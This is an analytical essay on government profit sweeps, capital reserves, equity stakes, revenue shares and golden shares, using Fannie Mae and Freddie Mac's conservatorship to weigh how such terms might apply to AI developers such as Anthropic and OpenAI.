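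The two companies had drawn about $187.5 billion from the Treasury by 2012 (National Mortgage Professional, 2012). By the end of 2017 they had paid back slightly less than $279 billion (GlobeSt, 2018). *Total Swept from Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac*, a website critical of the sweep, puts total payments at $301.0 billion, or $109.5 billion more than the companies drew, which implies total draws of $191.5 billion. In September 2019 the agencies sharply raised the permitted reserve, and Fannie Mae began to keep its profits. Its net worth was $109.0 billion at the end of 2025 (Fannie Mae, 2026).

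### Why the government changed the terms

The government said it made the change because circular draws threatened the Treasury funding that protected the companies against losses. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Parties* notes that the fixed dividends had reached about $19 billion a year by early 2012. The cap was due to return at the end of that year, and each further draw to pay a dividend would then have left less money to cover losses, which investors who lent to the companies relied on. With a dividend that rose and fell with net worth, the companies would never again have to draw money from the Treasury to pay it.

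The government had reason to worry about a $19 billion dividend, which was far more than the companies' average yearly earnings. They had earned $95 billion in the 37 years before 2008, or less than $3 billion a year, and then lost $108 billion in 2008 alone.

A November 2011 forecast by Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that advised the Treasury, also supports the government, although the shareholders cited it for their own purposes. It projected combined profits of more than $20 billion in 2014, followed by a gradual decline to about $13.5 billion a year. The companies would then have fallen short of their annual dividend by about $5.5 billion at first, and the gap would have widened as each draw on the Treasury raised the next dividend. On these figures, the spiral would have taken about 18 years to use up the roughly $258 billion that remained of the Treasury's promise in 2013, if the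 two companies are treated as one.

The shareholders replied that the forecast was out of date by August 2012 and that both agencies knew it. House prices were recovering, and the companies had made more than $11 billion in the first half of the year, when their dividends were roughly $9.5 billion. In July, FHFA officials had received minutes of a Fannie Mae meeting at which the company's treasurer predicted "golden years" of earnings. Fannie Mae's own projections showed average profits of more than $11 billion a year through 2022, roughly enough to cover its dividend, with more than $116 billion of the Treasury's promised funding still unused at the end of that period.

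Those projections left out the tax assets. Fannie Mae's finance chief, Susan McFarland, later testified that on August 9, 2012, eight days before the amendment, she told the Treasury that reversing the write-down of those assets would probably add about $50 billion around the middle of 2013. An FHFA official, Mario Ugoletti, had sworn that neither his agency nor the Treasury foresaw the reversal in early 2013, but under questioning he said he did not know what the Treasury had thought.

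The shareholders also cite evidence of what officials wanted. A Treasury document from the day before the amendment listed the companies' improving performance, and the chance that they would soon earn more than the 10 percent dividend, as reasons to act promptly. Another from the same day stated that taking all future profits would make clear the companies would never be allowed to return as profitable entities. Jim Parrott, a White House adviser, wrote on the day of the announcement that the change had closed off the possibility of their ever going "(pretend) private again".

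The shareholders chose these quotations for their complaint. The government's lawyers did not contest the facts in their brief, because at that stage they had to assume that properly pleaded allegations were true. Even so, the documents make it hard to believe that circular draws were the only concern. They suggest that at least some officials wanted to stop the companies from rebuilding their capital and leaving government control.

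The 12 percent option, which the shareholders pointed to, could also have stopped circular draws without a sweep. It let a company add unpaid dividends to the preference without drawing any money. In the worked example, if a company paid no cash for two years, its balance would grow to 110 and then 123.2. In the third year it could pay that year's dividend of 14.78 and the 23.2 it had missed, return the balance to 100 and keep about 16. The option would have protected the Treasury's promise, but if profits had stayed low, it would have been expensive for the other shareholders because the unpaid dividends would have kept growing at 12 percent.

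A simpler rule would have been to pay the smaller of the 10 percent dividend and the year's earnings. In the example, the company would pay 4, 10 and 10, never draw money to pay a dividend, and keep 30. The Treasury could fairly object that it would lose income in bad years and gain nothing in good ones. That objection supports charging more in good years, but it does not explain why the Treasury needed to take everything.

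The government's stated reason is therefore a much better justification for lower payments when the companies were weak than for unlimited payments when they were strong. Anyone designing a sweep for another kind of company could keep the lower payments and still cap what the company pays when it is strong.

### How a sweep differs from a tax, a royalty or a dividend

A profit sweep takes all of a company's net worth above a set level, so it can reach money that the company did not earn that year. A profits tax takes a percentage of the company's profit for the year, while a royalty usually takes a percentage of its sales, whether or not it makes a profit. An ordinary dividend is a payment that the directors choose to make to all holders of a class of shares.

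The invented company from the first section had an income of 50 and a net worth of 30. The table shows what it would pay under each arrangement in three different years. Each year starts with a net worth of 30, and the table leaves out any effect of one payment on another.

| Arrangement | Surplus of 6 | Loss of 4 | No surplus, but investors put in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits tax of 20 percent | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
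| Royalty of 5 percent of income | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary dividend | Whatever the directors decide | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Sweep with a reserve of 30 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The last column matters most for a company that depends on investors. New investment raises net worth, and the basic formula cannot tell it apart from profit. The company would hand over the whole 10 without having earned anything. (Fannie Mae's agreement dealt with new shares separately, through the rule that sent the proceeds toward the preference.)

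The loss year also reduces what the company pays later. The company finishes that year with a net worth of 26. If it then earns 6, its net worth reaches 32, and it pays only 2 because it may first refill its reserve. Many tax systems similarly let companies deduct past losses.

Directors can normally withhold a dividend and keep the money for new equipment or a bad year. The terms of Fannie Mae's senior preferred stock also left the dividend to the board's "sole discretion", but that discretion meant little once a conservator held the board's powers and had agreed to the sweep.

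### Applying the formula to an AI developer

In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI developer has a net worth of $60 billion, nearly all of it from investors. The table shows what happens if it loses $40 billion a year or earns $8 billion a year, each with a small permitted reserve and with one equal to its opening net worth. In every case, the state has promised to cover any negative net worth. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

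| Yearly result | Permitted reserve | Payment in year 1 | Payment in year 2 | Draw in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Loss of 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Profit of 8 | 10 | 58 | 8 | 0 |
| Profit of 8 | 60 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The loss-making developer with the small reserve loses $40 billion in a year, which reduces its net worth from $60 billion to $20 billion. That is still $10 billion above the limit, so it pays the state $10 billion. The following year it needs $30 billion from the state. With the larger reserve, it pays nothing in the first year and needs only $20 billion in the second.

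The state's net cost is $20 billion either way. But if draws add to a preference and payments do not reduce it, as at Fannie Mae, the developer with the small reserve ends up owing $30 billion instead of $20 billion. It owes the extra $10 billion only because the state took that amount and then returned it. Without a state promise to cover losses, the small reserve would also make the developer insolvent sooner, after about fifteen months instead of eighteen.

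With the small reserve, the profitable developer's first payment is $58 billion, of which $8 billion is profit and $50 billion is investors' capital. To take only the profits, a government would have to set the reserve at or above the opening net worth and raise it whenever investors put in more money.

Accounting changes could also inflate the payment. A developer that has lost money for years may have large future tax savings that it does not yet count as an asset. If it became reliably profitable, it might add them to its balance sheet all at once, as Fannie Mae did, and owe the state far more than it earned. Converting Anthropic's notes into shares would similarly raise its net worth. A contract could exclude such changes by name, or base the payment on cash left after costs and planned investment.

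Fannie Mae could pay $59.4 billion on a largely non-cash gain partly because it was a huge financial company that could borrow easily. An AI developer whose net worth consisted mostly of chips and data centers might have to sell or borrow against some of them to make a similar payment.

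## Limits on building capital reserves

The amount a sweep takes depends on how much capital the company may keep. The Treasury and FHFA first lowered this limit year by year for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then began raising it in 2017. The companies now keep all their profits, but neither is close to leaving conservatorship.

### The permitted reserve from 2012 to 2026

| Date of change | Permitted reserve | What the Treasury receives |
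|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | $3 billion each in 2013, then $600 million less each year, reaching zero on January 1, 2018 | All net worth above the reserve, in cash |
| December 2017 | $3 billion each | Cash above the reserve, plus $3 billion more liquidation preference at each company |
| September 2019 | $25 billion for Fannie Mae, $20 billion for Freddie Mac | Cash above the reserve, plus a preference that rises as the companies fill it |
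| January 2021 | FHFA's full capital requirement, including buffers | No cash until a company meets the requirement, but a preference that rises with its net worth |
| January 2025 | No change | No change, except that the Treasury regains its veto over release |

The Treasury Department (2021) described most of this history when it announced the January 2021 change. By 2017 the reserve had fallen to $600 million at each company, very little for businesses guaranteeing trillions of dollars of mortgages. That December, just before the reserve would have fallen to zero, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and FHFA's director, Mel Watt, restored it to $3 billion.

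Even that was too little, because Congress cut the corporate tax rate in the same month, which reduced the value of the tax savings the companies had put back on their books in 2013. Both ended the year with a negative net worth and drew about $4 billion between them.

The reserves allowed in 2019 were much larger. Within a year, Fannie Mae had built up about $21 billion and Freddie Mac $14 billion. The January 2021 agreement replaced the fixed amounts with a limit that changes with capital requirements. According to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company may keep its profits until it has met every capital requirement and buffer for two consecutive quarters.

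The 2021 agreement also let FHFA release a company from conservatorship without the Treasury's consent, once the company had settled its major lawsuits and held high-quality capital equal to 3 percent of its assets. In January 2025 the two agencies withdrew that permission, and FHFA agreed to ask for public comment before any release. They did not change the rules on keeping profits.

### A growing claim instead of cash

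Under the 2019 terms, the Treasury let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep earnings in exchange for a larger liquidation preference, which rose by a dollar for each dollar a company added to its reserve. ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury, FHFA Allow GSEs to Retain $45B in Earnings* (2019) puts the limits on these increases at $22 billion for Fannie Mae and $17 billion for Freddie Mac. Since 2021 the preference has risen with every quarterly gain in net worth.

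Freddie Mac's shareholders other than the Treasury get nothing from its new profits. Freddie Mac's *2Q 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) reports net income of $3.84 billion for the quarter. The company paid the Treasury no cash, but it assigned slightly more than the whole profit to the Treasury's senior preferred stock, leaving common shareholders with a loss of $9 million.

A company cannot outgrow the Treasury's claim by retaining earnings if the claim rises as fast as its net worth. Fannie Mae's net worth was $116.5 billion at the end of June. The Treasury's liquidation preference, which rises by the same amount as net worth one quarter later, was due to reach $238.0 billion by the end of September. If Fannie Mae earns another $10 billion, both figures rise by $10 billion, and the Treasury's claim still exceeds the company's net worth by about $121 billion. The combined preference for Fannie Mae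 and Freddie Mac is now roughly $388 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. That is about twice what the two companies drew from the Treasury.

Cash dividends will resume once a company meets its full capital requirement. Each quarter it will then owe the smaller of the 10 percent dividend on the preference and that quarter's increase in net worth. This is close to the rule that would have stopped circular draws in 2012, but the preference has grown for years since then. Ten percent of Fannie Mae's $238 billion preference is $23.8 billion a year, and the company earned $7.7 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would again hand over everything it earned, although it could keep the capital it had already built.

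### Four good quarters and a bad one

Suppose a firm starts with a net worth of 3, earns 10 in each of four quarters and then loses 25. The table compares the results under three sets of terms. Under the first, the firm keeps its earnings. Under the second, a sweep leaves it a reserve of 3. Under the third, the firm keeps its earnings while the state's preference grows, as at Fannie Mae since 2021.

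| | Keeps earnings | Sweep, reserve of 3 | Keeps earnings, preference grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the state over four quarters | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Net worth before the loss | 43 | 3 | 43 |
| Net worth after the loss | 18 | −22 | 18 |
| Draw from the state | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Increase in the state's preference | 0 | 22 | 40 |

The swept firm made a net profit of 15 over the five quarters, yet it ends up owing more than it owns. After paying the state 40, it has to ask the state for 22.

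At that point the state is 18 ahead in cash, the same amount the other two firms still have in their own accounts. The sweep has moved the reserve from the firm to the state without destroying any money, so the firm survives only if the state sends enough of it back. If the state had capped its promised support at 15, the firm would be 7 short and could fail.

On the terms in the last column, the firm gets through the bad quarter without help. It loses 25 of its retained earnings, but the state's preference stays 40 higher because the terms raise the preference when net worth grows but do not lower it when net worth falls. If the firm later earns the 25 back, the preference rises by another 25.

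### Why the companies cannot leave

A company needs capital before a conservator can safely release it, but a sweep of its earnings prevents it from building that capital. From 2013 to 2019, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could each keep no more than $3 billion, however much they earned. Getter (2021) notes in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* that they could not raise the money elsewhere either, so only the government could make it possible for them to build the capital they needed for release.

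It partly did so in 2019, but the companies still need much more capital. The strictest measure of their strength is common equity tier 1 capital, roughly the part of net worth that belongs to common shareholders and can absorb losses. At the end of June, Fannie Mae had a net worth of $116.5 billion. Subtracting $120.8 billion of senior preferred stock, $19.1 billion of other preferred stock, and $9.2 billion of tax assets and other items left common equity tier 1 capital of minus $32.7 billion. By the end of September, the deficit had shrunk to $30 billion (Once, 2026, *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year*).

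The table below shows the sums needed, in billions of dollars, as of June 30, 2026. The 3 percent row uses the 2021 condition for release as a benchmark. That row and the last row are calculated from the companies' figures.

| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth | 116.5 | 77.8 |
| Common equity tier 1 capital | −32.7 | −13.6 |
| Extra capital needed to reach 3 percent of assets | about 166 | about 131 |
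| Extra capital needed for the full requirement | 208 | 161 |
| Years to earn the full amount at the pace of early 2026 | about 13½ | about 11 |

The companies can operate despite the shortfalls because FHFA has made the capital requirements non-binding during conservatorship, but the shortfalls would matter a great deal if the companies were released.

The Treasury could remove a large part of the shortfall without anyone paying cash. If it exchanged its senior preferred stock for common shares, Fannie Mae's common equity tier 1 capital would rise to about $88 billion. That is above the $66 billion minimum but well below the $143 billion required with buffers. Existing common shareholders would bear the cost. The investor Michael Burry, who sold his common shares in October, thinks such an exchange could dilute them by at least 90 percent.

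Selling new shares is the other way to raise capital. The 2021 terms let each company keep up to $70 billion from share sales, but only after the Treasury has used all its warrants and the main lawsuits are over. Even the full $70 billion would leave Fannie Mae $138 billion short. Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered selling 5 to 15 percent of the companies' stock for about $30 billion. This would cover about 8 percent of the combined shortfall, and only if the proceeds went to the companies rather than the Treasury.

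The sale has since stalled. In June 2026 President Trump described it as "not a rush", shortly after giving FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, a second job as acting director of national intelligence. In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to take up the ownership question in the next year or the year after (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). A month later Pascus (2026) treated the effort as over for now in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

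Releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after eighteen years of conservatorship requires replacing the government's backstop as well as the missing capital. The two companies support roughly 70 percent of US home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026), and the investors who buy their mortgage securities rely on the government's support. Experts quoted in Delouya's *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (2026) warn that without an explicit guarantee, those investors would want higher returns, and homebuyers would probably pay for them.

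Fannie Mae's business looks strong enough to attract investors. Fannie Mae (2026) calculates that its second-quarter profit, annualized, would be a 10.8 percent return on the common equity it is supposed to hold. The Treasury's claim and the politics of mortgage rates are much bigger obstacles to attracting them.

### What an AI developer needs a reserve for

Fannie Mae needs capital mainly to cover its losses when homeowners stop paying mortgages it has guaranteed. An AI developer has no such losses, but it faces several other costs that a small reserve could not cover.

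Computing is the largest financial risk, because Anthropic's commitments fall due whether or not its customers keep buying. Anthropic can also lose a supplier. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move away from SpaceXAI would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. That move alone could use up a $3 billion reserve like Fannie Mae's old one.

Legal claims can also be large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records a liability for a lawsuit only when a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. A sweep based on net worth could therefore take the company's money before a lawsuit is decided, leaving it with nothing to pay the claim if it loses.

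The bills for rented computing and researchers' pay have already reduced a developer's net worth by the time it learns that a new model is disappointing. Customers may then move to a rival's better model while the developer is paying for another attempt.

A developer might also stop releasing models on purpose, for example because tests had found dangerous behavior. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a pause cost it half of that, which is only an assumption, and it could not cut its costs, it would have about $2.8 billion less each month. A reserve of $3 billion would cover about a month of that shortfall, and a year-long pause would take $34 billion. The loss would probably be smaller if every developer paused at once, and it would start slowly because customers could keep using the existing models.

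Anthropic could pay for such a pause today out of its investors' money, which a sweep with a low reserve would take.

### Where the comparison with mortgage companies fails

FHFA can calculate a sensible reserve for Fannie Mae because the company guarantees millions of similar loans. The capital rules weight each loan by risk, using measures such as its size relative to the house's value, and add buffers for a severe recession. Fannie Mae's full requirement is $194 billion, or about 4.4 percent of its assets. Nobody has comparable records of failed AI models or safety pauses. A developer makes a few very large investments, so even good records might not help much to predict how the next one will turn out.

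An outside regulator would struggle even to count a developer's known obligations. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (early September 2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at more than $180 billion, based on the company's own announcements. The total in the November filing was about five times as large. A conservator would have access to the contracts, but it would have to revise the reserve each time the company signed another.

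Guarantee fees made up almost 81 percent of Fannie Mae's net revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae's earnings rise, equity nears $106B*, and they continue for as long as borrowers hold their mortgages. An AI developer's customers who pay by use can leave much faster, so the developer needs a reserve it can spend quickly. Cash therefore matters more than net worth, which may consist largely of chips.

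In one respect, the public has less reason to insist on a reserve at an AI developer than at Fannie Mae. If Fannie Mae ran out of money without state support, the losses would spread to everyone who held its securities and to people trying to buy homes. If one AI developer failed, its suppliers and investors would lose heavily, but many of its customers could switch to another model. The strongest public reasons for a developer to hold a reserve are to compensate people it has harmed and to cover its costs during a pause.

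The most important difference is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could operate with almost no capital because the Treasury had promised to cover their losses. The Treasury still has about $254 billion available for them, and Freddie Mac calls its agreement with the Treasury critical to keeping it solvent. If a government held an AI developer to similarly low reserves without promising to cover its losses, the company could not survive one bad quarter.

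### The case for a cap

One argument for limiting reserves is that managers tend to waste spare cash. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that they often prefer to spend it on weak projects rather than return it to shareholders. An AI developer with more profit than good projects to fund might do the same, or might save enough money to ignore investors and regulators.

This is a weak reason for a cap during a conservatorship, because the conservator already approves the budget and can refuse a wasteful project. A cap could even make spending worse. If the state takes whatever is left at the end of the quarter, managers have a reason to spend it first, and renting more computing for research is an easy way to do so. A conservator appointed to slow a developer down would then have to keep rejecting projects that the cap had encouraged. Hoarding may not be a serious risk in this industry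 anyway. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Morningstar lists free cash flow that isn't used up by the next generation of computing among the things it wants to see from Anthropic.

A cap on reserves makes more sense after the conservator has left, because directors could otherwise use savings built up during the conservatorship to pay for the training run that the state had stopped. But a direct rule against that kind of training would target the danger more precisely, and would still work if investors offered to pay for the run.

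The argument about public money is stronger. A state that has promised to cover a company's losses might reasonably want to collect the company's surplus before managers can lose it. In the example above, the state gained 18 in cash under the sweep. If the final loss had been 60 instead of 25, the state would have paid a net 17 either way, by covering a gap of 17 at the firm that kept its earnings or by collecting 40 and then paying out 57 under the sweep. The sweep never costs the state more as long as the state pays in full and the firm behaves the same way with or without it.

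The Treasury nevertheless argued in January 2021 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac should keep more capital to "stand in front of and protect taxpayers". This is consistent with the arithmetic, because governments rarely save the earnings they take. The Treasury spent the companies' payments along with its other revenue, so it would have had to find new money for a large draw, quite possibly during a recession. Capital held by a company is available immediately and does not depend on a vote or on a limit set years earlier.

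The purpose of an AI developer's conservatorship should decide how much capital the developer may keep. A government that mainly wanted revenue could set a low cap if it was also willing to cover large and sudden losses. A low cap would work against a government that wanted a more careful developer, because a company with only a month's reserve has a strong reason to release its next model on time. That government could instead let the developer keep enough for a year's pause in a separate account, and allow withdrawals only for computing bills, legal claims and pauses that the conservator had approved. Managers could not waste that money on other projects, and the developer would not need a new state grant each time it delayed a model.

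## Equity stakes, revenue shares and golden shares

A government can take some of a company's money, or gain a say in some of its decisions, without appointing anyone to run it. The Trump administration has done this repeatedly since mid-2025, mostly with chipmakers, mining companies and quantum-computing firms. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but by Cato's breakdown only 15 of the 41 deals had closed, four had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced. No leading AI developer is known to be on the list.

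### Intel: shares that follow the board

In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, to the US Department of Commerce for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded Intel all of that money. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military.

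Intel describes the stake as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the department must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government.

The government does have some influence over whether Intel sells its chip-manufacturing business. It holds warrants to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in that business falls below 51 percent within five years. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports that the government's existing shares were worth $36 billion in April 2026, or about $83 each. At that price, the government could have used the warrants to buy $20 billion of shares for $4.8 billion. Intel may still sell the business,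 but doing so then would have transferred roughly $15 billion from its other shareholders to the government.

The government has a claim on 9.9 percent of any dividend Intel pays. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government's return so far has come from the share price, and it must sell shares to turn that return into cash. If Intel fails, the government loses the value of its shares but owes nothing.

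The 2025 deal gave the government a larger financial claim on Intel but less power to make it build factories. Under the Biden administration, companies that received large CHIPS grants had to share returns above an agreed projection, and the government could reclaim money from those that broke their commitments. The deal removed both terms from the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. It also released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

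Intel consented, but perhaps not freely. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board materials in which a government lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The materials also record advice that refusing would have consequences.

### Nvidia and AMD: a cut of sales

The chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licenses. Nvidia's finance chief said later that month that officials had expressed an "expectation" of payment but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025).

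The rate rose for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for half of the proceeds. Huang offered 15 percent and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The chips enter the United States for inspection before going on to China, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff on entry.

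Nvidia's managers still run the company, although the government decides whether they can make these sales. Shareholders keep whatever surplus remains and bear any losses, while the government gets paid whether or not Nvidia makes a profit.

A percentage of revenue can take a much larger percentage of profit. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $60 to make and deliver. A 15 percent revenue share leaves $25 of the $40 profit, and a 25 percent share leaves $15. At 50 percent, the company loses $10 on every chip.

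The arrangement seems to have raised little money so far. Nvidia earned about $60 million under the first licenses, so a 15 percent share would be $9 million. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, but those approvals were not sales. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia made limited shipments and had stopped them by November.

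A revenue share applied to all of a developer's sales would collect far more than a sweep of its earnings. A 15 percent share of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have given the state about $5 billion and raised the company's operating loss from $1.26 billion to more than $6 billion. Investors would have had to supply that money, much as they would under a sweep with a low reserve.

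### US Steel: a veto without profits

A golden share lets its holder veto named decisions but carries little or no claim on profits. The US government received one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. According to Lawfare, the share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over moving US Steel's legal home abroad, relocating jobs, and reducing or waiving planned investments.

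Nippon Steel receives the profits and bears the losses. Its managers make the decisions unless the government objects. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, intervened. According to the Wall Street Journal, he had warned the company that Trump would use the golden share.

A golden share in an AI developer could let a government veto the sale of the company, the transfer of model weights abroad or cuts to safety research. It would suit a government with a short list of things to prevent, but would be much less useful for getting the company to do something new. It would also provide no money, so a developer that could not pay for its computing would still run out of cash, even if the state had forbidden it to cut its budget.

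The veto over reduced investment keeps money in the business, possibly in a project that managers would rather abandon, whereas a profit sweep takes money out.

### What the government had to offer

The government got these terms because Intel needed its grants, Nvidia needed export licenses and Nippon Steel needed approval for its purchase. A stake in Nvidia would be harder to arrange, since Nvidia has no grants like Intel's to convert. Trump said in November 2026 that he would have "loved" to take one but worried about legal problems. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that the Democratic majority in the next Congress would definitely look into the existing stakes.

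AI developers increasingly need the government's permission to release models. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the government held up releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026. Officials could offer quicker clearance in exchange for shares, or a developer could offer shares to seek it. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but a stake obtained this way would make it harder to trust the government's judgment about whether a model was safe to release.

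### The bill for a half-owned industry

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, would give the government much more than any of these deals. The bill, which remains a proposal, would make companies pay a tax in shares, and those shares would go into a public fund.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly gross receipts from AI. The bill's U.S. Senate text defines AI businesses to include data centers, the chips and computers used in them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Companies that also have other businesses would first have to separate them from their AI businesses.

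The developer must issue new shares to the fund until the fund holds 50 percent of the company. If a developer has 100 shares, it issues another 100 to the fund. Existing shareholders keep their 100, but each share now represents half as much of the company. The developer receives no money for the new shares. The fund gets the same proportion of every class, so it receives voting shares as well as shares with only a financial claim.

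The bill imposes a one-time initial tax and also taxes later share issues, including shares given to staff. The Congressional Research Service and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* describe this as a one-time transfer, which is true only of the initial tax. For every share a developer sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the fund, which would make raising money more expensive. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to bring the fund's holding to 60 percent.

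A seven-member commission within the Treasury Department would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the Senate would confirm them. Separate seats would go to people representing labor and security interests, and to people with experience in public funds, AI and privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

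The commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives on each company's board as those votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect the commission's representatives from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of shareholders' returns.

Half the votes would give the commission a great deal of control. Even if every other shareholder voted against it, the result would be a tie, and in most elections some shareholders do not vote. Special share classes could complicate this. At Anthropic, the fund would presumably receive half of the Class T shares, which elect most of the board, and this might leave the fund deadlocked with the trust that holds those shares now.

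The fund would receive half of any dividend. If a company failed, the fund's shares could become worthless, but the fund would owe nothing to the company's lenders. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue any insolvent company, AI or otherwise. Congress could still use other money for a rescue, but developers would have no promise like the one the Treasury made to Fannie Mae.

### Where the yearly 5 percent would come from

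The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus administrative costs. The money would go toward direct payments to Americans and needs such as health care, education and housing. But the fund would start with shares and no cash, and market value is only an estimate of what the shares would sell for.

The gap could be large at OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A half stake would be worth $426 billion, and 5 percent of that is $21.3 billion a year, or about $63 for each American. OpenAI would have to pay $42.6 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $21.3 billion, because the other shareholders would receive the same amount. It has no operating surplus to cover any of those dividends.

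The same problem could arise at a profitable company. In the table's example, a company is worth 1,000 and the fund owns half of it. The fund needs 25 a year, so the company must pay 50 a year in dividends.

| Company's yearly profit | Dividends needed | Dividends as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 percent |
| 50 | 50 | 100 percent |
| 20 | 50 | 250 percent |
| Loss of 10 | 50 | No profit to pay from |

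A company worth 20 times its yearly profit would have to pay out everything it earned to meet the fund's spending target. Investors often value fast-growing companies at far more than 20 times profit, because they expect profits to rise. The target would therefore be hardest to meet at the companies with the most ambitious growth plans.

An alternative is to sell shares. The bill provides that no distribution "shall require" a sale, which seems to let the commission keep its shares without clearly forbidding it to sell some. If the commission sold 5 percent of its holding every year and the company issued no new shares, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years. The tax would not replace the shares the commission had sold. Selling could work financially if share prices rose quickly, but the commission would also lose the votes attached to those shares.

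Some cash could come from other companies in the fund. The bill covers chipmakers, several of which already make large profits. Their dividends might pay for much of the distribution while AI developers continued to invest. The bill gives the commission no express power to borrow against its shares.

Congress could also spend less than 5 percent. The bill authorizes that amount but leaves the spending to later legislation, so no company would automatically owe the fund any cash. A smaller payment would be the simplest solution, though probably unpopular once people expected the money.

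Alaska's oil fund, which S. 4825 cites as a model, owns a wide range of investments that it can sell, and the state bases withdrawals on the fund's average value over five years. The bill would average the value over only one year and put all the money in a single industry. A private company's valuation can come from its most recent share sale, so one funding round at a high price could double the amount Congress was authorized to spend from the company's shares, even if the company had earned nothing more.

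### Would the fund act like a profit sweep?

The commission would have a reason to want dividends and the votes to press for them. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, generally lets directors pay dividends out of any net worth above a small amount of legal capital. A developer could therefore pay out much of the money its investors have put in, even if it had never made a profit. The roughly $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet would cover annual dividends of $42.6 billion for about three years if the company spent nothing else.

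That would resemble a sweep with a low reserve, but it could be worse in one respect. A sweep takes nothing once net worth falls below the reserve, while the 5 percent target depends on the share price, regardless of what the company can afford.

The commission would also have good reasons to resist dividends. For every dollar it received, another would go to private shareholders, whereas the Treasury took the whole payment at Fannie Mae. Large dividends could slow a developer's growth, which would reduce the value of the fund and later distributions. The commission must also consider solvency, and its members would not lose their jobs for refusing to support a dividend.

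The bill would probably create steady pressure for dividends, especially after a few years of public payments, but it probably wouldn't lead to a sweep. Congress could remove most of that pressure by limiting distributions to dividends received and the proceeds of sales the commission chose to make. The payments would then start small, because AI developers now have little cash to spare, and might stay small for years.

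### OpenAI's much smaller offer

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic has also supported the general idea of a sovereign wealth fund. In doing so, neither company agreed to give up a specific number of shares.

In July, the Financial Times reported a more specific plan. Citing two people familiar with the talks, it said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading American developers each put 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle similar to Alaska's fund. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* called the conversations very preliminary, and the article said the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

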